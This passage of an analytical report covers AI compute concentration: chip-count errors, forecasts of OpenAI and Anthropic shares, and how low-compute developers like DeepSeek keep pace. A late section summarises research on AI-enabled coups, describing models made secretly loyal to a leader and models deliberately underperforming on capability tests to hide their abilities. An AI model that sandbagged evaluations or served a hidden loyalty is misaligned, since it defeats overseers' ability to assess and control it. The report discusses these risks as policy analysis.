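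Even a chip's location can be ambiguous. Crawford (2026), in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*, cites a Reuters report that Hong Kong held a stockpile of about 600,000 Nvidia H200s bound for the mainland. The Chinese government had so far let in only limited numbers. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stockpile had almost as much capacity as the median smuggling estimate. None of these chips were running, and whether they count as China's depends on the definition used.

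Estimates also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, Epoch AI published its figures on developers' compute for December 2025. If the world's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year in between, nearly half of the chips that existed in September were added after December.

### How an actor could pass half unnoticed

Suppose analysts estimate an actor's share at 45%, with a 90% interval of 35% to 55%. If their error follows a normal distribution, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the estimate, so one standard deviation is 10/1.645, or 6.1 points. The 50% threshold is 5 points above the estimate, or 0.82 standard deviations. The chance that the true share exceeds 50% is therefore 1 − Φ(0.82), or about 21%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

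An interval of ±10 points around the 45% estimate is realistic, which is 22% of the estimate in each direction. For comparison, the 90% interval for OpenAI's compute extends 28% below the median and 25% above it, and DeepMind's extends 36% below and 61% above. Epoch AI's interval for Google's TPUs, which doesn't depend on guesses about how the chips are used, is narrower, at 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, or about 18% on either side of its midpoint.

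The 21% applies to the date of the data. By the time the estimate is published, the actor's share of the stock will have moved closer to its share of new chips. The table starts from a 45% share, with the world's stock growing 2.5-fold a year. It keeps the error at ±10 points, on the assumption that counts of old and new chips are equally distorted.

| Share of new chips | Likely share after two quarters | Chance it is above half | Likely share after three quarters | Chance it is above half |
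|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 39% | 4% | 38% | 2% |
| 45% | 45% | 21% | 45% | 21% |
| 60% | 51% | 53% | 52% | 66% |

An actor that takes 60% of new chips has probably passed 50% of the total by the time an estimate of 45% appears. Its share rises more during that delay if total capacity is growing faster. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the actor's share would rise from 45% to about 54% in nine months.

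More precise data wouldn't solve the problem of delay. If the interval were only ±3 points, the chance that an actor had a majority on the date of the data would fall from 21% to 0.3%. But if that actor were taking 60% of new chips, the chance of a majority two quarters later would still be 61%.

The normal distribution also treats errors in both directions as equally likely. Smuggling always makes the smuggler's share look too low, so the distribution understates the chance that an actor hiding chips has more than half. If an actor estimated at 45% had secretly acquired another 3% of the world's compute, about what smugglers are thought to have taken to China, the chance that it was above half would rise from 21% to 37%. Chips that analysts miss elsewhere make the actor's share look too high and cause false alarms.

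None of this casts much doubt on the American majority. The five American hyperscalers alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 14.2 million H100e. For their true share to be only half, analysts would have to have missed 8.4 million H100e belonging to others, more than five times the top of the smuggling interval, or credited the five with 4.2 million H100e that others owned. But for an actor near 50%, the same errors could easily put the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold.

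### Earlier warnings and better counts

Regulators could allow for error by acting before an actor's estimated share reaches 50%. If they want no more than a 5% chance that the actor already has over half of the world's AI compute, and their error is ±10 points, they should act when the estimate reaches 40%. For a 1% chance, they should act at 36%.

These levels assume that the actor's share is stable. For an actor that takes 60% of new chips, keeping the chance at 5% would mean acting at a share of 28% if estimates were two quarters old, and 20% if they were three quarters old. A single warning level of 20% would also flag Google, which owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute but takes only about a quarter of new chips. It would be better to base the warning level on an actor's share of recent deliveries as well as its share of the stock. Because many warnings would be false, a warning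 should lead to closer measurement rather than a penalty.

A chip registry could supply that measurement. Makers would record each chip's serial number and first buyer, and owners would report any sale or move. The CNAS paper includes draft text for a related requirement that exporters notify the US government about AI chips. Such records can reveal that chips are missing without showing who has them, as when Nvidia's check on Megaspeed compared imports with inventory and found 50,000 chips missing. Inspections can fail too. One broker's $120 million order was large enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia's staff, but Epoch AI lists its 2,400 chips among those smuggled.

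Location checks could help find chips that have moved. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, a policy institute at Georgetown University. He and his colleagues compared five kinds of check and found that only physical inspections and "ping" tests were good enough. In a ping test, a trusted server times a signal's trip to the chip and back. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometers from the server. The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did.

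The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require location checks on chips. Feldgoise expects the checks to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but says nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. The checks also can't show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia would pass even if a Chinese company were renting it.

Requiring owners to report their holdings and largest tenants every month would fill part of that gap. It would shorten the delay and replace many of the analysts' guesses. The United States could require this of its own companies, which own most of the world's AI compute, but not of Chinese companies. Gaps in China's numbers would matter less to the result, though, than gaps in the numbers of the company near half of the world's AI compute. If a government were near half instead, only other governments could check its reports, and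 they would need its permission to inspect its data centers.

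## OpenAI and Anthropic: how soon fast-growing companies could reach a majority

Outdated estimates matter most for companies whose share is rising quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 18% of the world's operational compute at the end of 2025, and both are growing faster than the rest of the industry. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis expects them to control most of the world's compute by the end of 2028, and in an illustration by Epoch AI, they reach a majority in 2029. That majority would be split between two competitors.

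### Patel's forecast in gigawatts and in performance

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel estimated that OpenAI started 2026 with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with slightly less, and that each would end the year with more than 5. That is about a third of the compute the world adds in 2026. Given the contracts the two companies have already signed, he expects them to take 40% to 50% of new compute in 2027, reaching half by the end of that year. The world would add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and roughly 70 in 2028.

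He was less definite about the companies' share in 2028. The host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), pointed out that if each company kept tripling its compute, they would have about 100 gigawatts between them by the end of that year. The guest called this a very aggressive goal and said that reaching it would require 70% to 80% of the year's new compute.

These figures are enough to rebuild the forecast. The two companies had about 3.3 gigawatts at the end of 2025. A third of the additions in 2026 and 45% in 2027 would bring them to about 36. The world's starting total is less clear. Epoch AI's count of operational chips implies about 17.5 gigawatts, but Patel agreed that the total would exceed 200 by the end of 2028, which implies about 50. He may be using a broader definition of AI compute. The table uses both starting totals.

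| Date | The two companies | Share of gigawatts, world starting at 17.5 | Share of gigawatts, world starting at 50 | Share by performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 13 GW | 28% | 17% | 25–31% |
| End of 2027 | 36 GW | 37% | 28% | 36–39% |
| End of 2028, taking half of new compute | 71 GW | 42% | 35% | 42–44% |
| End of 2028, taking three-quarters | 88 GW | 53% | 44% | 53–56% |

In the last column, each gigawatt added from 2026 onward counts as four gigawatts of older hardware because, according to Patel, new chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation. The ranges in that column cover both starting points.

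If OpenAI and Anthropic take three-quarters of new compute in 2028, they reach a majority of world compute measured by performance, but they reach one measured in gigawatts only if the world started from the smaller total. If they take half, they fall short on every measure.

Better chips can't change that last result. The companies' share of the stock moves toward their share of new chips, so taking half of new chips can't give them more than half of the stock. More efficient hardware only gets them closer to half sooner. The forecast therefore depends on the two companies taking well over half of the compute the world adds in 2028. They would need 63% to 68% of it measured by performance. Measured in gigawatts, they would need just under 70% with the smaller starting total and 92% with the larger.

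Other projections are much lower. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's Mega Data Center Sprint ahead of its Mega-AI IPO*, cites a forecast in the construction newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic will have 9.5 gigawatts in 2027 and just over 15 in 2028. OpenAI told investors it was planning 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Key Context's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Even if OpenAI reached 30 gigawatts two years early, the two companies would have about 45 gigawatts at the end of 2028, or 23% to 27% of Patel's world total.

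OpenAI's plans may have grown since that memo. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*), designed for three times the power both companies had at the end of 2025. OpenAI also raised its expected compute bill by 43% between February and July (Stan 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Patel also counts chips that Amazon uses to serve Anthropic's models to Amazon's own customers, so his totals are somewhat larger than what the two companies run themselves. Still, the gap is wide enough that his forecast looks closer to the top of the plausible range than the middle.

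### Why the two companies might outbid everyone else

Patel's main reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic earn more from a chip than anyone else does. Compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million per megawatt per year. He estimates that Anthropic's revenue has reached as much as $50 million per megawatt used for inference, and Anthropic can spend the difference between revenue and cost on training. Parekh gives similar figures for a planned site in Louisiana with 245 megawatts of usable compute. Leasing the chips might cost $200 million a month, and using all of them to serve customers might bring in $1.3 billion a month. Per megawatt, that is about $10 million in cost and $64 million in revenue a year.

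A company with that margin can pay prices that would ruin its competitors. Patel says SpaceX has already sold compute to Anthropic and Google for $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, which could cover the cost of building that compute in about a year. He thinks other owners will also sell their compute when they can't earn as much from their own models.

But at $10 million to $15 million per megawatt, almost anyone can make money by downloading an open model and selling access to it, so OpenAI and Anthropic have many rival bidders. Patel thinks they would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to take 70% of new compute. At $50 million, Anthropic would be paying as much as it now earns.

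The company as a whole also earns much less revenue per dollar of compute than these examples suggest, because so much of its compute goes to research. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), which is about two dollars of revenue per dollar of compute rather than five.

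Dwarkesh Patel added two reasons to expect concentration. Teaching a model a skill costs the same however many people use it, so the developer with the most users pays the least per user. When compute is scarce, the developer with the best model can also charge a higher markup and use the profit to buy more compute. If models start learning from the work they do for customers, the most widely used model would also learn fastest.

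He worries about how this affects the world's supply of labor. Each year, by his figures, frontier developers' computing power grows four- to fivefold and the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds, so the number of AI workers at a given level of ability rises more than tenfold. If OpenAI has the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2026, tenfold annual growth would give it 10 billion in 2029, more than the number of people on Earth. He also fears that a government might delay the release of new models while their developer kept using them internally to build better ones, which would leave the public years behind the company.

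The calculation assumes that AI can do whole jobs, which he says it can't yet. A company could also have 10 billion AI workers with 20% of the world's compute, so the calculation doesn't depend on having a majority. Neither man could describe a convincing way to keep power dispersed.

### Epoch AI's illustration

In May 2026 Epoch AI gave what it called a naive illustration, in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their combined share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

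The fourfold growth rate is based on OpenAI, which tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its chips became more efficient. The threefold rate is how fast the world's stock of computing power grew in 2025. Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026 because the hyperscalers were again increasing their spending by about 70%, and each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. Together, those increases would make purchases grow only about 2.2-fold, so threefold growth is at the high end of what this spending supports.

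If both growth rates stay constant, the joint share is multiplied by 4/3 each year:

share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

A 20% share that grows by a third each year doubles after ln 2 / ln(4/3) = 2.4 years, reaches half after ln 2.5 / ln(4/3) = 3.2 years, and reaches 80% after 4.8 years.

This calculation goes wrong as the share gets large. The leaders are part of the world total, so if they keep quadrupling while the total only triples, everyone else has to grow ever more slowly. After 4.8 years, just before the leaders reach 80%, everyone else's compute would have to start shrinking. After 5.6 years, the leaders would have all the compute in the world. Reaching 80% within five years therefore means taking nearly all new compute and eventually taking over capacity that others already use, as Anthropic did when it rented a data center from SpaceX. Epoch AI warns that this could be difficult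 and expensive because much of that capacity is committed under long contracts.

The alternative is to hold everyone else's growth constant and let the leaders pull up the total. Let R be the leaders' compute divided by everyone else's. At a share of 20%, R is 20/80 = 0.25, and the leaders reach half when R = 1. If the world triples in the first year, everyone else's growth factor r must satisfy

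0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × r = 3

which gives r = 2.75. R then grows by a factor of 4/2.75 = 1.4545 a year, and reaches 1 after ln 4 / ln 1.4545 = 3.7 years. This takes half a year longer because the leaders' own growth keeps raising the total they are measured against. Reaching 80% takes 7.4 years instead of 4.8.

The table applies both calculations to other assumptions. The lower rate of world growth is based on You's estimate that new capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year.

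| Starting share | Leaders' yearly growth | World's yearly growth at the start | Years to half, constant world growth | Years to half, constant growth of everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (two companies) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 20% (two companies) | 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 20% (two companies) | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| 10% (one company) | 4-fold | 3-fold | 5.6 | 6.75 |

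Small changes in growth rates move the date by years, so the growth rates matter more than the choice between the two calculations. OpenAI's forecast suggests some slowing. OpenAI expected capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027, which Epoch AI takes to mean perhaps 12. Its power capacity would then be growing 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold.

Epoch AI's illustration is also closer to Patel's forecast than the dates suggest. In the illustration, with constant growth in world compute, the two companies would take 30% of new compute in the first year, 40% in the second and 53% in the third. Patel's figures for 2026 and 2027 are nearly the same as the first two. If the illustration starts at the end of 2025, the companies would hold 47% of the world's compute at the end of 2028. The main difference is in 2028, when they would take about half of new compute in the illustration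 and three-quarters in Patel's forecast. Contracts support his forecast least for that year.

### What could slow them down

Shortages are the obvious limit, but they affect a company's growth differently from its share of world compute. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, now expect the world to add up to 50 gigawatts of datacenter capacity in 2027. They quote the investor Brad Gerstner, whose hunch is about 25, and reply that more than 24 gigawatts is already in an advanced stage of construction at 40 campuses due that year.

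Suppose Gerstner is right, and the world started from 17.5 gigawatts. If delays affected everyone equally, the two companies would end 2027 with 34% of the world's power capacity instead of 37%. But if they still got the 22.5 gigawatts that Patel expects, they would have 49%. An industry-wide shortage could therefore bring a majority closer, since the highest bidders would get most of the available capacity.

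Chips may soon be scarcer than the buildings to house them, according to Ontiveros and colleagues. Dwarkesh Patel estimated that about $6 billion spent on chip factories would produce enough chips for another gigawatt every year, and that each gigawatt could earn $100 billion a year. The incentive to expand is large, but suppliers far down the chain respond slowly. Carl Zeiss, which makes the mirrors for ASML's machines, only recently accepted that it would need to supply mirrors for about 100 machines a year by 2030. Patel doesn't expect AI developers to pay such suppliers to expand in the next few years, because money is also scarce.

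Electricity is a limit mainly because it takes time to get. An analyst cited by Parekh says the leading developers could pay more than $12,000 per megawatt-hour, compared with a typical wholesale price of $50, and still make a profit on inference. They can therefore buy their own generators instead of relying on the grid. Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators for $3.4 billion (Stan, *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports*, 2026). That adds about $2 billion per gigawatt to the cost of an AI data center, which is already $50 billion or more per gigawatt. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants planned for data centers' own use. Many may never be built, but the total is more than Patel expects the world to add in three years.

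Money looks like a harder limit. An amended filing puts Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) explains that the company procures compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and that some power contracts run for 20 years. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. After a year of weak sales, the contracts meant to give Anthropic a majority could instead force it to give up capacity. OpenAI is also exposed, since it projected in a July presentation that it would use up $278 billion in cash.

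The whole industry will also need to borrow. SemiAnalysis projects about $11 trillion of investment between 2024 and 2029, of which some $5 trillion would be debt. Patel expects borrowing on that scale to push up interest rates for everyone, and guesses that Meta might pay 8% instead of today's 5% to 6%. Politicians would then have another reason to restrict data centers, besides electricity bills and jobs.

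The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 was an early test of whether investors would keep funding AI companies. US share indexes were at seven-month lows when Anthropic went public in November, yet its shares closed 17% above the offering price on the first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion. That would cover little more than a year of commitments, since $70.7 billion in obligations falls due in the year from September 30.

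A longer slump would slow everyone's building, but it might hurt the leaders less than smaller companies that have no comparable revenue and would lose access to credit first. In that case, the leaders' share of compute would rise even as their growth slowed. The hyperscalers, by contrast, have other businesses to support them.

Rivals can also refuse to sell. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply most of Anthropic's compute and compete with it, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that they could "prioritize their own compute needs." Patel himself doubts that Google, Meta and Amazon would give up enough compute for two other companies to take 70% to 80% of the new supply. He sees Meta and SpaceX as the most likely challengers because they build data centers before they have a tenant and can decide later whether to use the chips or rent them out.

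SpaceX could quickly take back the capacity it provides to Anthropic. Either company can end one of their agreements on 90 days' notice starting in January 2027, and the other starting in March, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). At full delivery, the agreements are worth about $3.1 billion a month, which buys roughly 0.9 to 1.5 gigawatts at the prices Patel quotes. That is up to 30% of the 5 gigawatts that Anthropic should have at the end of 2026. Anthropic is trying to reduce this dependence by leasing chips directly and housing them in dedicated data centers, a program it calls Anthropic Direct.

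Safety decisions could also slow the two companies. Patel noted that both had held back their best models, which lets competitors with weaker models catch up in what they can charge. The two companies' revenue per megawatt then stalls, and so does their ability to outbid others for compute. He considers this the main thing that might prove him wrong.

### Does a joint majority count?

The majority threshold applies to a single actor, but OpenAI and Anthropic make decisions separately. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its seven founders' company has 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and an independent trust can choose a majority of the board. OpenAI has no part in either. The two companies also compete for the same customers and chips.

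The coalition argument leads to the same conclusion. If OpenAI and Anthropic split Patel's majority equally, each would have about 27% of the world's AI compute. Either company would then face opponents with the remaining 73%, including the other company, which would have every reason to join a coalition against it.

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit each other's share of world compute. In Epoch AI's illustration, one company that starts with 10% needs 5.6 years to reach half at constant world growth. If both companies started there and quadrupled their compute every year, they would each reach 50% only when they together held all the world's compute. Neither could pass half without outgrowing the other. A majority for one company therefore requires something that neither forecast includes, such as a merger, a collapse or a lead in AI research that one of them keeps to itself.

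A joint majority would still increase some dangers. An American president who wanted to command most of the world's compute would have to control at least three companies today, but would need only two if OpenAI and Anthropic held a majority between them. If the two merged, nobody else could match their combined compute. German competition law accounts for this kind of case with its presumption of group dominance.

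If OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models by similar methods and both missed the same flaw, most of the world's AI workers could be unreliable at once, even if the two companies had not agreed on anything. Separate ownership does not protect against this, though it does give each company a reason to look for faults in the other's models and publicize them.

OpenAI and Anthropic already share some backers. Amazon put $50 billion into OpenAI in February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), and is also a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers. Amazon probably has little formal influence over Anthropic, because Anthropic's strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. It has more leverage as a supplier. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all kept their next chips for themselves, OpenAI and Anthropic might never reach a joint majority, and companies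 that a count of users leaves out would have decided the outcome.

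## Anthropic and DeepSeek: strong models built with small shares of compute

Anthropic depends on competitors for most of its chips, yet it built some of the strongest models of 2026. At the end of 2025 it used about 1.19 million H100e, or 7% of the compute running worldwide and about two-thirds of what OpenAI used. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have far less and are only months behind. If developers can build models this good with such small shares, an actor might be able to dominate with much less than half of the world's compute.

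### How much capability a small share buys

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks AI models, placed it at the frontier on all three of its tests of agentic work. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, more than 7 points ahead of the next model. Anthropic added a lot of compute during 2026, but probably little of it went into this model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) treats Fable 5 as the delayed release of Mythos, which it assumes finished training in mid-February.

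In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dylan Patel said that the leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, while Anthropic will have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Two hundred megawatts is about 1% of the roughly 17.5 gigawatts running worldwide at the end of 2025.

Most estimates put the best Chinese and open-weight models four to eight months behind the leading models. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. Epoch AI also finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. The US government's testing center, CAISI (2026), judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind in April. In cybersecurity,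 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, according to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's June figure of 6%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October. These figures are hard to interpret because a few points on a test can represent a large or a small difference in what a model can do.

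The Chinese developer Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, compares very differently with American models depending on the test. It beat Fable 5 at front-end coding in one popular ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by government testers, found a wide gap in hacking. The best American models took full control of the target program in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models 28.5.

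It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues find that open models take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first reasoning models, and five to six months with the first reliable agents. But Cloutier and colleagues add that developers can train a model for public benchmarks, and that they themselves still prefer Fable 5 for their own work. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap may be widening. Comparisons of released models also leave out any models the leading developers have not yet released. If Mythos was ready in mid-February, Anthropic had it for almost four months before customers got Fable 5.

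### How developers with less compute keep up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) asks whether a developer can make up for having a tenth of its competitors' compute. MiniMax and Zhipu AI are in roughly this position, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the two combined. They could invent more efficient methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the output of the leaders' models.

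DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer building a strong model with little compute. Training its R1 reasoning model took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1. A developer with small training runs can also take a chance on an unusual method, because a failed run wastes less compute. But the leading developers can run more experiments and pay researchers more, and many of the most important ideas in the field came from OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI therefore doubts that smaller developers innovate faster overall.

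Copying can be quick. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. Still, a copier has to work out which details matter and then perhaps spend three months on a new training run, while the leader keeps advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so copying hasn't removed their need for research.

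Training on a stronger model's output, usually called distillation, probably helps more. DeepSeek used R1's output to improve several smaller models, with these results on a mathematics test and a science test:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
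| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Anthropic has accused MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek of distilling its models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* puts the alleged scale at over 13 million exchanges for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot, but says DeepSeek's much smaller use probably had a negligible effect on its models. Distillation like this can work with around 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

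Distillation doesn't replace a developer's own training. Beren, who works at the AI developer Zyphra, writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that training on another model's output mostly gives a model a starting point. The big gains come afterward from reinforcement learning, in which the model practices on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Kyle Chan made a similar point in written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, and added that Chinese researchers publish innovations of their own. Epoch AI concludes that distillation could make up for having several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

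By a rough calculation, if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 25 months to reach the leader's present level. Chinese developers take about seven months, in which time efficiency improves only 1.9-fold. Closing the tenfold gap that quickly requires another factor of about five, and distillation could supply much of it.

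The leaders also put only a small part of their compute into any one model. Patel says that the main stage of training for Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A Chinese developer with 200 megawatts could in principle match that run if it stopped everything else, but it couldn't match the research Anthropic used to decide what to train.

### Why a strong model is not enough

Dominance means being able to prevail over everyone else even when they resist, and a good model alone isn't enough for that. At a million white-collar workers per gigawatt, the figure used earlier for capable AI, a developer with 200 megawatts could run the equivalent of 200,000 workers. With the same model and 5 gigawatts, Anthropic could run the equivalent of 5 million, or 25 times as many.

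DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights. That spreads its influence, but it also lets other companies run the models on their own chips, and DeepSeek can't stop them. Anthropic keeps its weights private but runs its models mostly on rented hardware. Neither company is close to dominating anyone, so their success doesn't refute the majority threshold. But it suggests looking for ways a company with a minority of compute could use good models or good timing to gain greater power.

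### Better software

Effective compute, which counts software as well as chips, may be a fairer measure of strength than chips alone. Suppose an actor has a share s of the world's compute and software m times as efficient as everyone else's. It has a majority of effective compute if

sm > 1 − s, or m > (1 − s)/s

With 20% of compute, the actor therefore needs software more than four times as efficient to outweigh the other 80%. The last column shows the required advantage as a lead in time, again assuming that efficiency triples every year.

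| Share of world compute | Efficiency needed, relative to everyone else | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| 30% | 2.3 times | 9 months |
| 20% | 4 times | 15 months |
| 10% | 9 times | 24 months |
| 7% | 13.3 times | 28 months |

No developer has a lead like those in the lower rows. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the top American companies are at most two months apart, which is worth a factor of 1.2. A company with that advantage over everyone would still need 45% of the world's compute. A seven-month lead, the average American lead over China, would lower the requirement only to about 35%. This calculation probably overstates the leader's software advantage, since part of the American lead comes from having more chips.

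If AI sped up research tenfold, a company two months ahead would have a lead equal to 20 months of progress at today's pace. Its software would be about 6.2 times as efficient as its rivals', so 14% of the world's compute would be enough.

The formula also treats efficiency as a single number. According to Epoch AI, some innovations, including the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute in larger training runs. A small holder that invented such a method would gain less from it than a large holder that copied it.

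### Concentrating compute on one contest

Most of the world's AI compute isn't used to compete for the best model. By Epoch AI's estimates, half of the compute that the five leading developers used at the end of 2025 was 3.06 million H100e, or only about 19% of the world's operational compute. An actor that gained control of that half would therefore have had as much compute for frontier AI as the rest of the group combined.

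The share needed for research alone is even smaller. Patel estimates that a leading lab puts 50% of its compute into research, 10% into developing its final models and 40% into serving customers. If all five developers divided their compute this way, half of their combined research compute would have been just under 10% of the world's total.

These figures depend on where the chips come from. Epoch AI's estimates of Google's operational compute range from about 3.4 to 4 million H100e, more than half of what all five developers used. But if Google had given all of it to DeepMind, the other four developers would still have had 4.5 million, minus whatever they were renting from Google. DeepMind would have needed 28% of world compute, instead of 19%, to match those four by adding chips from outside the race.

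Competitors can also concentrate their compute. Meta could move the chips that rank its posts and advertisements to frontier research much faster than it could build new data centers. An actor that concentrates its compute therefore keeps its advantage only until others decide that frontier research is worth giving up other uses of their chips. Patel's account of labs moving compute from customers to research suggests that some already think it is.

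### Rivals who don't unite

The argument for one half assumes that everyone else can combine. Lanchester's square law, a model of combat by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester from the First World War, gives an idea of how much a weaker side can gain when its opponents don't. In the model, each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemy units firing at it. If A and B are the sizes of two equally skilled forces,

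dA/dt = −cB and dB/dt = −cA

It follows that A² − B² stays constant during the battle. Fighting strength therefore grows with the square of a force's size.

If compute shares are treated as forces whose strength is the square of their size, an actor with 30% has a strength of 30² = 900, and each of ten rivals with 7% has a strength of 7² = 49. If the actor fights the rivals one at a time, it loses 490 in total and beats them all with √410, or about 20 of its original 30 points, left. If all ten rivals unite, they have a strength of 70² = 4,900 and win easily. Any five of them would also beat the actor, since together they have 35%.

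A leader facing n equal rivals who never cooperate needs at least 1/(1 + √n) of total compute to win. That is 41% against two rivals, 31% against five and 24% against ten. The number of rivals can therefore matter as much as the leader's share.

However, this result depends on the square. If both sides lose units one for one, the 30% holder beats four rivals but has only 2 points left to face the fifth. The order of the fights and the rivals' unity then no longer matter, and the dividing line is again half.

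Competition in AI doesn't usually destroy chips, so neither version fits well. The closest equivalents are cyberattacks, price wars and bidding for scarce hardware, where a large actor might defeat smaller ones one at a time. AI companies also have commercial reasons not to unite. Amazon, Google and SpaceX each gain revenue by renting compute to Anthropic, but each shares any harm from a stronger Anthropic with the others. An openly hostile actor would be more likely to make them unite.

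### Turning a head start into lasting power

The remaining route requires only a short lead, provided the actor uses that lead before others catch up. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups describes how a frontier project could extend a temporary advantage by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors, or sabotaging them. The project might also keep its best systems to itself. Developers already use models internally for months before release, and once AI speeds up AI research, a few months could amount to an enormous gap in capability.

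Forethought describes several ways to turn that gap into control of a state. Someone with exclusive access to the best hacking systems could take over a government's deployed military robots and drones. A leader who had replaced human researchers with AI could have each generation of models make the next one secretly loyal to that leader, until loyal systems reached the military. Outsiders might not notice, because such models could deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities. A small group could also use AI to design and build its own weapons.

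The attacker needs enough compute to stay ahead of the people who might detect or stop the plan, and that could be a small share of the world's total. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain leads the race with 20%. The attacker's chances also depend heavily on what the state has already automated. Hacking military robots is a way to seize power only if the military has many of them, and by then it may have better defenses.

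Anthropic's models have earned it money to buy a growing share of the world's compute. If a company reached a majority this way, the majority would result from its success, and a regulator who waited for a majority before acting would act late. Selfish mining follows a similar pattern, since a pool with a third of the hashrate can earn extra rewards that attract more miners.

### Efficiency helps large holders too

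All four routes look less promising if the smaller actor's advantages spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens when hardware gets cheaper and algorithms get better. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and only $5 in 2021. They distinguish two effects of such improvements:

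- The access effect means that more actors can afford to train a model of a given quality.
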